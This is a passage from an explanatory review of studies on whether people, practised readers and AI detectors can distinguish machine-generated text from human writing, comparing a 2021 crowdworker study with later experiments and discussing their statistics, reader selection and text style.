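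The researchers then used the volunteers' answers to train a model to write hints that lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment with these hints, accuracy rose to 63.7%. This shows that the choice of clues matters, but not that people had learned to detect AI-generated text by themselves. They could see the hints while they judged, and the wording of a hint can give away the answer. The Instructions training offered only general advice, which evaluators had to apply to each text on their own.

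## Later tests with other readers and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with the same kinds of text, crowdworkers and instructions. The later studies are conceptual replications, which test a similar question but change the readers, the texts or the model, and often all three. Some don't measure whether people can tell machine text from human writing. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowdworkers rated the quality of stories, and they rated GPT-3's as at least as good as human ones. The researchers took this as confirming Clark and colleagues' findings, though for one of the datasets they had cut the human stories to their first ten sentences.

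### Two early responses

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked people to rate 200 human stories and 200 GPT-2 stories, none longer than 150 words, from 1 to 5. The raters did not have to guess who wrote them. Three English teachers gave the human stories an average of 4.38 for coherence and GPT-2's stories 3.73. For relevance to the prompt, the averages were 3.82 and 2.54. Crowdworkers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them an average of 3.44 for relevance, while three other groups gave the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71, so the result depended on which group the researchers compared.

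The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, giving the human stories 3.49 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 2.70. The teachers had not needed to see the stories together, but they rated all 400 and said they needed 10 to 20 to settle on a standard. Most of the crowdworkers rated only one or two.

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave crowdworkers a more specific task and far more preparation. Workers earned $40 for a course that ended with a test, and those who passed earned $3.50 per paragraph. They marked each faulty passage in short news paragraphs and labelled it with one of ten error types, such as redundancy or self-contradiction, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. When every model used the same sampling settings, workers marked more incoherence and more factual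 and common-sense errors in text from the base model GPT-3 than in human text. With the most favourable settings, however, they marked as few errors in GPT-3's paragraphs as in human ones. Workers were not asked to guess the source, so the study has no accuracy figure to compare with the 49.9% from 2021.

### Ordinary readers and newer models

Most people still find the task hard when the text comes from newer models, though in several studies they did somewhat better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Language models wrote half of the texts. After the researchers removed low-quality work, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgments were correct. With that many judgments, the nine points above chance are very unlikely to be luck.

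Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", as in 2021. The learning effect was 0.1% to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible. Structured and factual texts were easier to identify than more complex genres. In the 2021 study, GPT-2's stories had been easier to spot than its recipes, so the ranking of genres seems to differ between sets of models.

Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) reports a higher figure from an open online quiz. Visitors judged 15 hotel reviews per quiz and were right 64.8% of the time across 7,066 completed quizzes. They chose to take part, many of them after reading a newspaper feature about AI and language, and could take the quiz more than once, so they may well be better at the task than the average person.

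Loth and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that people cannot reliably tell machine text from human text. Their 1,054 participants rated news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings of human texts and texts from six language models did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). But about 98% of the texts were machine-generated. If the 2,318 judgments were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text.

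A comparison with only 46 human texts can miss a real ability to tell human from machine writing. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/46 + 1/2,272), or about 0.15 standard deviations. The true difference would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.42 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. In the bell-curve model used above for the Czech experiment, that difference means 58% accuracy on single texts. Loth and colleagues would probably have missed a weaker ability, such as the 55% accuracy that evaluators reached after the Examples training in 2021.

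The paper gives a minimum of five texts per participant, but its 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments, an average of 2.2 each. It also reports that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35). This correlation may reflect suspicion rather than skill, because nearly every text was machine-generated and anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well.

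Counting the studies that found no clear ability to identify AI-generated content can mislead for a similar reason. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of such content, lists 17 in which the researchers were not confident that people had beaten chance. Accuracy in those 17 ranged from 28% to 67%, and in a small study even 67% may not be enough to rule out guessing.

### Practised readers

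The results that differ most from the 2021 finding come from people who often use language models for writing or study their output. Russell and colleagues tested freelancers on 300 English non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from US newspapers and magazines, and a chat model wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles. The readers saw one article at a time, without its title, and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict. They received no feedback on their answers.

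Nine people judged the first batch, which mixed human-written articles with ones generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four had little or no experience of using language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI-generated articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 52%. Like the evaluators in 2021, they were still confident, rating their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five, who frequently used language models for writing or editing, caught 92.7% of the AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 94%.

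Only the five frequent users went on to read the other four batches, which included articles written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. In two of these batches, the researchers had deliberately made the AI-generated articles harder to recognise. The five users' majority vote was wrong on 1 of the 300 articles.

That figure is for the panel as a whole, and its individual members made more mistakes. Across all five batches, they caught an average of about 87% of the AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. One member caught at least 86% of the AI-generated articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none in the last batch. The other four outvoted this reader, so the panel's score barely dropped.

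Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found similar skill across a broader set of texts. Their 19 readers were students and researchers in natural language processing who had experience with machine-generated text and judged texts in their native languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. In most tests, they saw a human text and a machine-generated one together and had to pick the human one. By the same bell-curve model, 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts, still far above any result in the 2021 study.

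*Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarizes this research by saying that detection ability "appears to depend on the reader". Wang and colleagues' results show that it also depends on the text. Their one reader of Arabic tweets saw them one at a time and was right 50.1% of the time over 900 examples. Another reader scored 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts, even though pairs should be easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tweets were hard because they were short and in several dialects, and that models write convincing Wikipedia articles because they were trained on so many.

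### Why the results differ

Practised readers may have done well in these later studies because of their experience, the way researchers selected them, longer texts, better pay, side-by-side display or the style of chat models. The first batch of Russell and colleagues' study best separates these explanations, because both groups of readers did the same task. The table compares both groups with the untrained evaluators who judged GPT-3 text in 2021.

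| | 2021, untrained evaluators | 2025, little experience | 2025, frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 390 | 4 | 5 |
| Selected for accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Typical length of text | Just over 100 words | About 640 words | About 640 words |
| Pay per text | $0.25 | $2 | $2 |
| Model | GPT-3 (base) | GPT-4o (chat) | GPT-4o (chat) |
| Accuracy | 49.9% | About 52% | About 94% |

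The less experienced readers had articles about six times as long as the 2021 excerpts and earned eight times as much per text, yet their accuracy was about the same. There were only four of them, and with 240 judgments in total, the margin of error is at least six points either way, so they could have been as accurate as the participants in *TURING*. But even with longer texts and higher pay, their accuracy was clearly far below 94%.

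Another study also suggests that longer texts are not enough to make machine writing recognizable, even to people who work with language. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 68 translators three complete Italian stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words, one by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two by GPT-4o. Eleven clearly separated the human story from the other two, but nine did so with the labels reversed. Farrell treats the eleven as evidence of analytical skill, but coin tosses would be likely to produce an 11–9 split. A better reading is that all 20 translators noticed a difference but did not know which story was human. Farrell chose the two GPT-4o stories because they had fooled students most often in an earlier experiment, so other stories might have been easier.

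Longer texts may still help people who know what to look for, but none of these studies tested this by giving practised readers shorter and longer versions of the same texts.

Seeing two texts side by side helps, as Karpinska and colleagues' crowdworkers showed when they judged the same stories both ways. Russell and colleagues' frequent users saw articles one at a time, so the display cannot explain their result. Side-by-side display probably raised the average in Wang and colleagues' study, but it is unclear by how much, because the texts changed along with the display. For example, Russian readers scored 100% on pairs of news articles and 80% on single academic summaries. Under the bell-curve model, someone who scores 80% on single texts would score about 88% on pairs, so the news articles were probably easier as well.

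Russell and colleagues chose their frequent users partly because they were good at telling AI text from human writing. One came from an initial group of five readers and had scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people who edited AI-generated text, often used language models and had a background in writing or editing. These ten first judged five articles that most of the initial group had got wrong. Five people passed by getting at least four right, and four of them then scored at least 90% on the full batch.

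The 94% in the table is therefore partly a result of the entry requirement. The later batches don't have this problem, because the readers had already qualified and all the articles were new. Across those 240 articles, the five readers' individual accuracy averaged about 90%, so their skill was real. Because of the selection, it is uncertain how common this skill is among frequent users. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, although some of them might have done well on easier articles.

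The frequent users' experience plausibly explains their skill, but the study can't establish that it does. People who notice style may be more likely to become editors, and editors may be more likely to use language models for writing. Two details are weak evidence, given so few people, that experience with AI-generated prose in particular matters. Three of the four less experienced readers did writing or editing work, so professional familiarity with text was not enough. The fourth used language models every day, but not for writing.

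The Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, which assigned feedback at random, provides better evidence that exposure can improve detection. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students also became more accurate with repeated exposure to AI participants in a live group chat, but the participants in *TURING* hardly improved with practice. People who edit a model's drafts know where the text came from, so daily work may provide something like the Czech experiment's feedback. Testing a random sample of frequent users, without an entry test, would show how strongly experience correlates with skill, but showing that experience causes the skill would require randomly assigning people to months of such work.

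**The style of chat models** is the explanation hardest to separate from readers' experience, because the experienced readers in these studies judged text from chat models, while the 2021 evaluators judged text from base models, which had human-written examples to imitate. Chat models have their own writing habits, which the frequent users had learned. These users mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%.

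The warning about style in the 2021 Instructions training was reasonable advice for GPT-3, but following it would have led Russell and colleagues' readers to discount some of their best evidence. Style helps only readers who know which habits to look for. The less experienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary but took any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of AI.

Some of this knowledge may be specific to one model. One frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch. Three others who had never used Claude caught nearly all of its articles. The skill carried over from one chat model to another for most of the group, but nobody in these studies tested whether it carries over to a base model such as GPT-3. The five might have done much worse on the GPT-3 texts from 2021.

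### Unnoticed differences

When people score near chance, the texts may contain no usable difference, or people may miss one that exists. If another reader or a tool scores much higher on the same texts, a usable difference exists. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that two automated detection tools reached 88% accuracy on the 500 texts that people judged with 59% accuracy.

Language models have become much better at detecting AI-generated text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models one document at a time, without web access or other tools, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 English texts by people (0.01%). The team includes a researcher at Google DeepMind and one at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. These ties could bias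 the results, but the models' answers are easy to score and Pangram's detector did about equally well.

The gap of 97 percentage points between recall and the false-alarm rate means that the human and AI-generated texts overlap very little in the features the detector uses. If both kinds of text had the same features equally often, any rule for sorting them would flag both at the same rate.

On the same 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) did so 94% of the time. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the documents were almost impossible to tell apart.

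The near-zero false-alarm rate may not hold for all writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram's detector had classified as human, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-generated. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, so their results do not show whether a good detector could identify GPT-3's 100-word excerpts from 2021. The errors that Dou and colleagues' crowdworkers marked suggest that short GPT-3 texts did differ from human writing on average, at least with some settings. It is unknown how accurately the best possible reader could have sorted Clark and colleagues' texts.
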